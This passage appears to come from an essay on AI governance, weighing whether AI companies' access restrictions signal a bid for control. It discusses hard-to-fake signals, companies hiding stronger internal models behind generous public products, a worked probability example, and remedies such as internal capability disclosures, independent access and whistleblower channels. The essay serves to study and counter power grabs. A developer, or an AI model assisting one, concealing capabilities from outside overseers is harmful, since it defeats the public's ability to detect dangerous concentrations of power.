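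Signs that are hard to fake are more reliable. If a company wants a capability for itself, giving up its own use of it defeats the purpose. A company with something to hide also takes a risk if it admits testers it did not choose and lets them publish. Even an end date becomes a strong sign if someone else can enforce it. Written promises are much weaker signs when outsiders cannot check them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives every company it covers less than 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outside parties can verify.

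Imitation also does some good, because a company that publishes fair criteria for dishonest reasons still has to follow them or risk being caught. A small security firm that qualifies gets the same access whatever the company's motives.

### A lead that customers never see

The table includes only restrictions that outsiders noticed. A company that treated all its customers well while a few of its staff secretly used a far stronger model would do very well on these tests.

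In such cases, the invented calculation can even get the direction of the evidence wrong. It assumed that people seeking control restrict access visibly 90% of the time. If they had learned to hide their best models behind generous public products, that figure might be 50%. A visible restriction would then lower the probability of control from 10% to about 7%, because people who weren't seeking control would restrict access visibly more often than those who were.

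The best reply is to apply the same tests inside the company by finding out who may use its strongest model, for what work, and who checks the records. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends disclosures that would help, particularly regular figures on what internal models can do and how much computing power they receive. Giving several independent parties access to the strongest models would help more, because they could notice a growing lead and respond to it. It would also create more opportunities for theft and misuse, so the developer would probably have to keep the weights on its own servers and let those parties use the model there. They would then depend on the developer to show them its best model, so the developer's employees would need a safe way to report that a better one existed.
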